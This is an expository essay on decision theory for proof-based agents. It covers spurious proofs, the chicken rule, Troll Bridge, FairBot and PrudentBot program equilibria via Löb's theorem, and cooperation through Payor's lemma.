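Slepnev tests the procedure on Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. The agent then takes either the second box or both. In Slepnev's program, U calls A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to work out the reward. Both calls return the same value, so S can prove from U's source code that taking only the second box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000, and the agent takes only the second box.

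Researchers use sentences about A itself because they want to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, as A does in Newcomb's problem. Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that if the payoff depended only on the action, one could replace A in the world program with a program that always does a, and see what U returns.

The difficulty comes from the word "if". In logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So if A does not do a, the sentence "if A does a, then U returns u" is true for every u, and proving it does not show what would happen if A did a.

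### Five dollars or ten

MIRI illustrates the difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent A can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. U returns 5 if A takes five and 10 if A takes ten. S can prove both facts from the definition of U, so A should take ten. But S may also prove "if A takes ten, then U returns 0", and A may find that proof first.

Benson-Tilsen makes the order of the search explicit. For each action, A has a list of possible payoffs and an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given sentence. A goes down the list and records the first payoff u for which PA proves "if A does a, then U returns u". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose that the list for taking ten begins with 0 and the list for taking five begins with 5. Let F be the sentence "A takes five". PA can prove each of these steps:

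1. If □F, then □(A does not take ten), because A takes only one bill.
2. In that case, □(if A takes ten, then U returns 0), because a sentence with a false "if" clause is true.
3. A then records 0 for taking ten, because 0 comes first on that list.
4. A records 5 for taking five, because 5 comes first on that list and PA can prove that payoff from the source code of U.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, A takes five. So □F → F.

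By Löb's theorem, PA proves F, and if PA is sound, the agent takes five dollars. PA has not proved anything false, because "if A takes ten, then U returns 0" is true whenever A doesn't take ten. Such a proof is called a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but its conclusion holds only because finding the proof stops the agent from taking the action.

Line 3 depends on the order of the search. If the list for taking ten began with 10, A would record 10 whatever PA proved about F, and it would take ten. The order also explains why the same argument cannot show that A takes ten. Suppose PA proves "A takes ten". A would still record 0 for taking ten if PA also proved that taking ten yields 0. The two proofs would make PA inconsistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency. So PA cannot prove that if PA proves "A takes ten", then A takes ten, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

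Benson-Tilsen works out what such an agent does for any finite number of actions. With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first payoff on the better action's list is lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff on the worse action's list. In the example, the first payoff on the better action's list is 0, and the other two payoffs are both 5.

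### Spurious proofs by accident

An agent that relies on another program's proofs has a similar problem. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a separate program Q gives A a proof. A checks the proof, and if it validly shows that some action is best, A takes that action. U returns 5 if A does action 1, and 10 otherwise. Let X be the sentence "if A does 1, U returns 5, and if A does not do 1, U returns at most 5". Q searches for a proof of X and gives it to A.

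If X has a proof, Q finds it and A does 1. Both halves of X are then true, the first because of how U works and the second because its "if" clause is false. S can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem X does have a proof. A therefore does 1 and gets 5 instead of 10, even though it checks every line of the proof and finds no mistake.

A designer could produce a searcher like Q by accident, even though Q looks malicious. Suppose U must do a long calculation before it returns 10. An ordinary proof that the agent should avoid action 1 must follow this calculation, which makes the proof longer, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay about the same length. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same searcher might pick the right action for a spurious reason, and its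 choice would not reveal the problem.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

To repair this, Nesov suggested adding a step before the others, and Slepnev included it in the 2011 agent. If S proves that A will not take action a, A takes action a immediately. This step is usually called *playing chicken with the universe*, or the chicken rule.

Suppose S proves a wrong payoff, such as "if A takes ten, then U returns 0". S also proves the right one, "if A takes ten, then U returns 10". Together they imply that A does not take ten, so S proves that too. But then the extra step makes A take ten, and S has proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, it never proves a wrong payoff for any action, and A can compare the right ones. A never uses the extra step, but having it in the source code prevents S from proving that A will reject a particular action.

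The argument needs S to be sound, not just consistent. Slepnev's post originally concluded that S would be inconsistent, but Slepnev corrected this after a reader objected. A consistent system can include the false axiom that it is inconsistent. Such a system would prove that it proves every statement, including that A will not do the first action A checks. From this it would prove that A does the first action and therefore does not do the second. The oracle would find no proof that A will not do the first action, but it would find the proof that A will not do the second, so A would do the second. The system would have proved something false without contradicting itself, because it cannot reproduce the oracle's answers.

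An agent without an oracle has to stop searching at some proof length. Its run is then a finite calculation, so S can prove what it returns, and consistency is enough. But to block a spurious proof that taking ten yields 0, the agent must find a proof that it does not take ten, which it can build by joining the spurious proof to the ordinary one. The rule therefore blocks only spurious proofs short enough for the joined proof to fit within the extra step's limit. Slepnev objected to earlier models of this kind because the limit was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program.

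Benson-Tilsen gets the same protection from the search order. If every list begins with the highest possible payoff, a proof that A will not take action a can only make that action look as good as possible, so it can't make A reject the best action for a worse one. Among agents that use an oracle and a fixed order, this is the only order that guarantees the best available payoff in every such world. Benson-Tilsen describes it as a form of playing chicken and takes the result as some evidence that such agents need to play chicken.

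One unattractive feature of the rule is that it works by preventing the agent from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen notes that it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Another is that the agent needs to prove a payoff for every action. It often cannot do this in a game between different programs, and Slepnev did not claim that the agent chooses well in such games.

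One reader proposed to identify spurious proofs directly, by rejecting "if A does a, then U returns u" when S has a shorter proof that A does not do a or that U returns u. Slepnev replied that proof lengths depend on details of the formal system, so someone could adjust the system to make the wrong sentence pass.

### The troll under the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a problem, discovered by Sam Eisenstat, that defeats agents with these safeguards. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". For an agent that decides by proof, the dumb reason is an inconsistent logic:

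- If the agent crosses and S is inconsistent, it gets −10.
- If the agent crosses and S is consistent, it gets 10.
- If the agent stays, it gets 0.

Anyone who accepts Peano arithmetic (PA) expects the bridge to hold. The agent looks for the highest payoff it can prove in PA and crosses if there is a tie. So it crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and it crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields either 10 or 0.

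Let c be "the agent crosses", and let p be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". S can carry out this argument:

1. Suppose □p, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since the agent crosses, S proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. Either result conflicts with p, so S also proves that the agent does not cross: □¬c.
4. From ¬c it follows that crossing yields 10, because the "if" clause is false. The agent crosses when S proves this, and S can verify that it has, so □c.
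5. S proves both c and ¬c, so it is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So □p → p, and by Löb's theorem S proves p.

The agent now has a proof that crossing yields −10 and a proof that staying yields 0, so it stays.

Unlike the agent in the five-and-ten problem, which proves that it will not take ten, the agent here never proves that it will not cross, so a rule triggered by proofs of inaction has no effect. Given p, the same steps show that the agent crosses only if S is inconsistent. The converse also holds, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that crossing yields 10. S can prove this equivalence, so if it could prove that the agent stays, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

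### Is the agent making a mistake?

Demski accepts that this agent is right to stay off the bridge. The bridge is safe only if S is consistent, and an agent that needs a proof before it acts cannot prove that S is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's belief that the bridge *would* blow up, as if stepping onto it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A commenter replied that the reasoning sounds sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, which means its logic is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up.

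Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the attack, so the move will fail. After some argument, Demski conceded that it can make sense to expect more bad moves after one that already looks bad. That expectation still makes no sense if the move looks bad only because the player expects to play badly after it.

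Another commenter distinguished the agent from an observer. An observer who knows the source code and sees the agent start to cross should conclude that the agent's logic is inconsistent. But the agent is deciding what to do, so it needs to know what crossing would cause. I think this is the right diagnosis in the case of pure proof.

 The theorem is a true statement about the agent's source code, but it doesn't answer the question the agent is asking.

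The case that the agent is making a mistake is stronger when it can weigh risks. In Demski's second version, the agent assigns probabilities, with 1 for anything S proves and 0 for anything S refutes. Under a form of the chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing probability 0 and stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

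Suppose that S proves that crossing yields −10 and that the agent crosses. The agent can't have crossed for the expected payoff, because staying is worth 0. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, S proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent becomes certain of it. The size of the loss hardly matters, since the agent would turn down a likely gain of 10 even if the payoff from the explosion were −0.000001.

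Experience doesn't necessarily help. Demski reports that an agent using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical claims and improving them over time, might cross safely for a long time and then stop once it finds the Löbian proof. An agent that learns by trial and error, without logical reasoning, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

Demski compares the agent's reasoning to *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what it would indicate about the world. In a standard objection to that theory, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The theory seems to advise against smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. Similarly, the agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of inconsistency.

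Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) considers two ways to get the agent across the bridge. The agent could follow logic more loosely, so that a proof doesn't make it certain, but Demski would want a principled reason for loosening it here. Or it could judge actions by an account of what they would cause that is separate from what it can prove. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski favoured learning such an account from experience, for instance from many safe crossings of similar bridges. A commenter objected that the agent would then be ignoring a conclusive proof that crossing yields −10. Demski accepted this, because an agent whose expectations always match what it can prove about "if I cross" will again be convinced by the argument against crossing.

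Agents without the chicken rule are open to spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than troll bridges, but the rule adds a clause that a troll can punish.

### A program that defects against everyone

The same mechanism can appear in a program that reasons about an opponent. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines a Prisoner's Dilemma program called DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection". DIMCID(k) looks for a proof, at most k characters long, that if DIMCID cooperates, then the opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. The aim is to defect first against an opponent that would exploit it.

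The program CooperateBot always cooperates, so DIMCID seems to have no reason to defect against it. Critch and colleagues set this pairing as an exercise, labelled it easy and gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show that the answer is wrong when k is large. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and let q be "the opponent defects". The sentence that DIMCID tries to prove is ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q, "at least one of them defects". Leaving out the length limit, the program satisfies

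p ↔ □(p ∨ q).

The rest takes three steps:

1. p implies p ∨ q, so □p → □(p ∨ q).
2. By the equivalence above, □p → p.
3. By Löb's theorem, S proves p.

The argument never uses q, so it holds for any opponent. A proof that DIMCID defects is also a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, then the opponent defects", because it shows that the "if" clause is false. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. With the limit restored, a bounded form of Löb's theorem gives the same result for every k above some threshold, and Duclaux and colleagues checked it by computer. Below the threshold, DIMCID may cooperate because it fails to find a proof.

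Critch had reached the same conclusion years earlier about a program called IndignationBot. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 1* defines it to defect if it finds a proof of "if IndignationBot cooperates, then the opponent defects", and otherwise to cooperate. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2* considers its game against CooperateBot. At first, either move by IndignationBot looks consistent with its code. It could cooperate because it found no proof, or it could defect, which would make the sentence true because that would make its condition false. Löb's theorem rules out cooperation, and since the proof uses no facts about CooperateBot, IndignationBot defects against everyone.

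IndignationBot and DIMCID search for the same sentence and respond to it in the same way. The only difference is that the original IndignationBot has no limit on proof length, so no real computer could run it. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* examines whether the missing limit causes IndignationBot's strange behaviour. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* concludes that it does not, because a version with limit k also defects against CooperateBot and everyone else when k is large. That version is the same as DIMCID(k), so the answer in the 2022 exercise contradicts an earlier result by one of the paper's authors.

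The 2022 paper proves that DIMCID defects against itself and against CUPOD, a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Both proofs apply the bounded form of Löb's theorem to the sentence "both programs defect". Duclaux and colleagues apply the theorem to a sentence about DIMCID's move alone, so their argument covers every opponent.

CIMCIC, a similar program in the same paper, avoids the trap. It cooperates if it finds a proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates, then the opponent cooperates". A short proof that CIMCIC defects would show that the "if" clause is false, which would lead to a proof of the whole sentence, and CIMCIC would then cooperate. It therefore has a form of the chicken rule built in.

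Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DIMCID(k) meets DUPOC(k), the bounded form of FairBot. The result about DIMCID also settles this question. For large k, DIMCID defects, so a sound system cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates. DUPOC therefore finds no such proof and defects as well.

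## Two unbounded provers that reason about each other

Löb's theorem makes DIMCID defect against everyone but makes two FairBots cooperate. The proof is short if the programs can search for proofs of any length. It also shows why simpler ways of reaching safe cooperation are fragile.

### Comparing code and running code

The simplest program that cooperates safely does so only with exact copies of itself. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program, now called *CliqueBot*, in the 1980s, well before Tennenholtz. As LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), Howard wrote the program in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula of recursion theory. The two versions follow the same rule but would defect against each other, because CliqueBot compares text, not behaviour. Adding a comment to one of two identical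 copies would also make them defect against each other.

A designer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept, but the list would cover only programs the designer had thought of in advance.

Another idea is to run the opponent's code and copy its move. This works against CooperateBot and against *DefectBot*, which always defects. It fails when two such simulators, A and B, play each other. To learn B's move, A starts a run of B. That run begins by starting a run of A, which starts another run of B, and so on. Every run is waiting for a result from the run inside it, so none of them ever returns a move. (Simulators that sometimes cooperate at random without looking can escape the loop.)

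### FairBot against a copy of itself

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It searches for this proof instead of running the opponent. The unbounded version uses an oracle to determine whether such a proof exists.

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual defection looks at least as plausible as mutual cooperation. If both copies defect, each does so because PA has no proof that the other cooperates, which is unsurprising, since the other doesn't. Nothing in this account conflicts with the source code. The search for a proof also seems bound to fail, because a proof that one copy cooperates would have to show that the other finds a proof, which would have to show that the first finds one, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues described a version with a limit on proof length to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty and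 asked what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that they would defect.

In fact, the copies cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved this first, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) included the proof in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". From the source code, PA can prove

p ↔ □p.

So p is a Henkin sentence. The right-to-left half, □p → p, is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so PA proves p. The oracle reports that a proof exists, and both copies cooperate.

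The argument for mutual defection wrongly assumes that PA has no proof of p. The rules of PA, not the source code alone, determine whether a proof exists.

### Two FairBots with different code

That proof takes advantage of the fact that the players are the same program, so one sentence describes both moves. Now suppose that one team writes FairBot₁ in Python and another writes FairBot₂ in C++. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of these lines:

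1. □B → A, and □A → B. Each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). From lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B. By Löb's theorem, from line 3.

The argument uses only line 1, which describes what the programs do, so the language and the comments make no difference. Payor's lemma gives a proof without Löb's theorem, but only for FairBots whose rule has a different form.

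The same argument does not work for defection, because PA cannot prove "if PA proves that both defect, then both defect". FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects rules out such a proof only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Barasz and colleagues note that the two FairBots can use different proof systems. Suppose both systems prove everything that PA proves, and PA can verify this. A proof in PA that both programs cooperate would give each program the proof it searches for. Line 3 therefore still holds, with □ standing for provability in PA, and the rest of the argument follows. The systems can even contradict each other. One could be *PA+1*, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other could be PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

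### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

If FairBot cooperates with a program Y, then PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, Y does cooperate. FairBot is therefore unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

The proof uses soundness once, to get from "PA proves that Y cooperates" to "Y cooperates". Consistency would not be enough for this step. Suppose a FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and its opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. The FairBot's proof system is consistent if PA is. It proves that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects.

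With the payoffs given earlier, a player earns 3 only by defecting while the other cooperates. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program earns more than 2 against FairBot. Two FairBots earn 2 each, so they form a program equilibrium.

PA cannot prove that FairBot is unexploitable, even against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. Since PA also proves that DefectBot defects, PA would be inconsistent if FairBot cooperated. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA+1 proves but PA does not.

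### Working out a match world by world

Let q be "the opponent cooperates with me". FairBot's rule is then the formula □q. Barasz and colleagues study *modal agents*, programs whose rules are formulas of this kind. The formula may also mention how the opponent acts against other, simpler modal agents, but every statement about the opponent must be inside a box. A modal agent's action therefore depends on what PA can prove about its opponent's behaviour, not on how the opponent's code is written. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even if they behave the same way.

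When two modal agents meet, each agent's formula refers to the other's move. For two FairBots, the equations are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. In provability logic, such equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, so the two formulas determine the outcome of the match. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that finds the solution without searching through proofs.

One way to find it by hand is to use a series of *worlds*, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each sentence is true or false at each world, and □p is true at a world if p is true at every lower-numbered one. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed sentence is true there, even □⊥. For sentences about these matches, PA proves the ones that are true at every world, and PA+1 proves the ones that are true from world 1 upwards. PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, proves those that are true from world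 2 upwards, and so on. After some world the moves stop changing, and these final moves are the real outcome if all these systems are sound.

A comment on *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* suggests thinking of the worlds as days. □p then means that p was true on every earlier day. FairBot cooperates on day 0, continues as long as its opponent has never defected, and defects forever after the first defection. The real match has only one round, but the picture makes the calculation easy to follow. Against DefectBot, it goes like this:

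- **World 0.** "DefectBot cooperates" is false, but the boxed version is true because there are no lower worlds. FairBot cooperates.
- **World 1.** DefectBot defected at world 0, so the boxed sentence is now false. FairBot defects.
- **World 2 and above.** DefectBot has defected at every lower world, so FairBot defects.

Both programs defect. The statement "FairBot defects" is false at world 0 but true at every world from 1 upwards, so PA+1 can prove it and PA cannot.

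### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 when it could safely earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw because many things that are not agents act like CooperateBot. In their example, someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating into a form that puts its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the host does. Nobody would feel obliged to spread the virus in return. *Intuitive cooperation* uses a simpler example, a rock that holds down the "cooperate" button. If the player cares about what happens to the other side, the payoffs change and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

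*PrudentBot* therefore applies two tests. It cooperates with a program X if and only if:

1. PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
2. PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second test checks whether X would cooperate even with DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot needs PA+1 for this because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and even against itself.

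The table shows this for FairBot, world by world. In each pair, FairBot's move comes second.

| World | FairBot's move against DefectBot | PA-only version and FairBot | PrudentBot and FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C, C | C, C |
| 1 | D | D, C | C, C |
| 2 and above | D | D, D | C, C |

At world 1, the PA-only version's second test checks world 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot fails the test, so the PA-only version defects, and from world 2 FairBot defects in return. PrudentBot's second test excludes world 0, because PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, and this assumption is false at world 0, where □⊥ is true. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every other world, so it passes PrudentBot's test.

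PrudentBot's final results, with its own move and payoff first, are:

| Opponent | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | C, C | 2, 2 |
| CooperateBot | D, C | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | D, D | 1, 1 |

PrudentBot cooperates with itself for much the same reason as FairBot. PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so both copies pass the second test, and Löb's theorem shows that they pass the first. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates without a proof in PA that its opponent does. The pair of FairBot and PrudentBot is a program equilibrium and, according to *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, also a strong Nash equilibrium, which means that even if both players change their programs together, they can't make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

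A modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot must test its opponent against some third program, such as DefectBot, if it is to defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent X considers only how its opponent acts against X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, and X's formula gives the same result for any two opponents that provably cooperate with X. So X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

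In the comments on *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire's blog post announcing the paper, a reader proposed two programs that defect against CooperateBot without using DefectBot. One defects if it can prove a contradiction. Otherwise, it cooperates if it can prove that its move will match its opponent's. The result about third programs implies that FairBot defects against both. The reader blamed FairBot, which would cooperate with everyone if its axioms were inconsistent, and argued that defecting against such a FairBot is the right move. LaVictoire still thought a good decision theory should achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot.

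### Provers of different strength

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, but PrudentBot is more sensitive to its opponent's logic. Each PrudentBot uses one system to prove that its opponent cooperates with it and another to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Two PrudentBots cooperate exactly when each one's second system can prove that the other's first system is consistent. PrudentBots with systems of different strength therefore don't always cooperate, although LaVictoire at first told a reader that they do, before correcting this.

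A PrudentBot whose first system was inconsistent could "prove" that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that this PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, its opponent's second system has to rule that out. Suppose one PrudentBot uses PA and PA+1, and the other uses PA+1 and PA+2. The first would need PA+1 to prove that PA+1 is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem. It therefore defects, and so does the other. If both had used PA and PA+1, they would have cooperated.

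LaVictoire's remedy is to use PA for the first test and a much stronger system, such as PA+100, for the second. This version cooperates with the original PrudentBot and also with a version that uses PA+99 for the first test and PA+1000 for the second. The stronger second test doesn't make the agent exploitable, because the agent still cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates.

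A small change to FairBot causes the same problem. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* considered a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Its formula is □□q instead of FairBot's □q. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. But PrudentBot defects against it, because PA+1 would again have to prove its own consistency to prove that this program defects against DefectBot.

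### No program is best against everyone

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four opponents in the table, but if any program can enter, no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Modal agents can't single out X by its code, but Barasz and colleagues found that even among modal agents, none does best against every opponent.

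A modal agent can punish sensible behaviour. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it defects against every unexploitable program. In general, if two modal agents act differently against the same modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

A reader of LaVictoire's post found another conflict. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate, where UnfairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X *defects* against UnfairBot. The agent would have to provably cooperate with FairBot and provably defect against UnfairBot, and so do both at every world, including world 0. But all boxed sentences are true at world 0, so a modal agent makes the same move there against everyone.

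Modal agents also can't take advantage of some opponents. JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. The best strategy is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which earns 3 from JustBot. A program that recognises FairBot's source code can do this, but a modal agent can't, because JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent.

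WaitFairBot is a family of programs, one for each whole number K. The program for K behaves exactly like DefectBot up to world K and can cooperate only above it. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection after a certain number of worlds. If K is larger than that number, the agent has settled on defection before WaitFairBot can cooperate, so the two never reach mutual cooperation.

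Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs like TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, and they consider PrudentBot good enough against the opponents it might plausibly meet. They could not turn this judgement into a theorem, and they left open whether a weaker standard of optimality would be useful.

### Defecting after the opponent has decided

Suppose FairBot₂ has already cooperated and FairBot₁ is about to print its move. Printing "defect" would earn FairBot₁ 3 instead of 2 and can't change what FairBot₂ has done. *Causal decision theory* seems to recommend defecting, because it judges acts by what they cause and not by what they are evidence for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

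But FairBot₁'s source code determines what it prints. A program that finished FairBot's search and then printed "defect" would have different source code, and FairBot₂ would receive that code as input. If PA is sound, it does not prove that this program cooperates, so FairBot₂ would defect and the program would earn 1. The situation in the objection, where FairBot₂ cooperates and its opponent then defects, never occurs.

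This answer should satisfy a causal decision theorist who is choosing which program to submit, because the submitted code affects the opponent's move. The harder case is an agent that chooses during the game, after its opponent has moved. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* argues that such an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of its own decision procedure, including where others predict that output. On this view, FairBot₂'s move depends on FairBot₁'s output even though that output doesn't physically cause it.

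Arbital adds that a causal agent would disagree with itself over time. In Newcomb's problem, it would pay $10 before the prediction to have someone threaten to shoot it if it took both boxes. After the prediction, it would pay another $10 to make that person leave. Similarly, it would want to submit FairBot and later want to change FairBot's output.

This inconsistency is a real problem for the causal view, but Arbital concedes that nobody has a general account of what would follow if a decision procedure had a different output. Spurious proofs and Troll Bridge show how hard it is to give one. FairBot avoids the question because it follows a fixed rule and never compares its own options. Its success shows that the rule works, but not that an agent comparing its options would arrive at the same rule.

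### Programs that nobody can run

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined here, are not computable. Before FairBot can defect against DefectBot, it must rule out infinitely many possible proofs that DefectBot cooperates. Without the oracle, it would keep searching and never return a move. LaVictoire and colleagues describe the oracle as a simplification. The method of worlds avoids the search only when both programs' formulas are given, and no program can derive such a formula from arbitrary source code.

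Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for programs that stop searching at a large enough limit. Critch and colleagues were less certain in 2022 and listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Even if the theorems hold, the searches may take far too long. When a reader asked how well a real PrudentBot would do, LaVictoire replied that a program searching through proofs would run out of time in an actual tournament before it found the Löbian ones.

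## Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots find the proofs they search for, but it gives little idea of how either one could reason its way to cooperation. James Payor found this unsatisfying as a model of choice. FairBot cooperates when it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Payor proposed a program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponents would cooperate if it did. Two such programs also cooperate, and the proof uses *Payor's lemma* instead of Löb's theorem. The lemma first appeared in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023).

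### Payor's lemma

The lemma states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. To put it into words, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and read □x as "the group verifies that everyone will cooperate". Call the group *trustworthy* if □x → x, which means that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. S proves each line:

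| Line | Formula | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology | A group that cooperates is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distribution, from line 1 | If the group verifies that it will cooperate, it also verifies that it is trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | If the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
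| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from line 4 | The group verifies that it is trustworthy. |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates. |

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so x would follow from it directly by that theorem. The lemma's proof instead derives x by using the lemma's assumption a second time. This works because the assumption is at least as strong as Löb's, as lines 1 to 4 show.

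Payor's lemma has a stronger hypothesis than Löb's theorem, which allows a proof with fewer rules. The proof uses neither internal necessitation (□p → □□p) nor the auxiliary sentence ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem. According to Critch, ψ is unnecessary because x already has the self-referential structure that ψ had to supply.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that Payor's lemma holds in every normal modal logic, meaning every logic whose box obeys necessitation and distribution, while Löb's theorem does not. For example, if □p means "someone knows that p", then □p → p holds for every p, because only truths can be known, and Löb's theorem would make every sentence provable. Payor's lemma avoids this problem because □(□x → x) is always provable in this logic, so the lemma's assumption holds only when x is already provable.

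### Three agents that check their group

Critch applies the lemma to three agents, A, B and C, who may use different proof systems as long as each extends PA. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □p now mean that all three systems prove p. This box still obeys necessitation and distribution. Suppose PA can prove the following about the agents:

1. If A's system proves □E → E, then A cooperates.
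2. If B's system proves □E → E, then B cooperates.
3. If C's system proves □E → E, then C cooperates.

If all three systems prove □E → E, then all three agents cooperate, so PA proves □(□E → E) → E. By Payor's lemma, PA proves E. Each agent checks that the group is trustworthy before joining it, and these checks support one another. The argument works for a group of any size.

Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this approach and about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The comparison is fair for a reader who doesn't already know Löb's theorem, but a mathematician has to prove it only once. Given the theorem, the earlier proof for two FairBots took four lines. Critch also mentions other strategies that make all three agents cooperate, but their proofs involve more nesting, with A reasoning about B's reasoning about C.

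One reader of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* asked whether the same argument would also prove "not E". It would not, because the agents have a rule that makes them cooperate given a suitable proof, but no matching rule that makes them defect.

A more serious worry, raised in another comment, was that an agent that could prove that no argument for cooperation exists would cooperate anyway, which sounds self-destructive. It would cooperate because the sentence □E → E is true if E has no proof, since its "if" clause is then false. The reply was that the agent can never find such a proof, because a system that proved "I do not prove E" would prove its own consistency.

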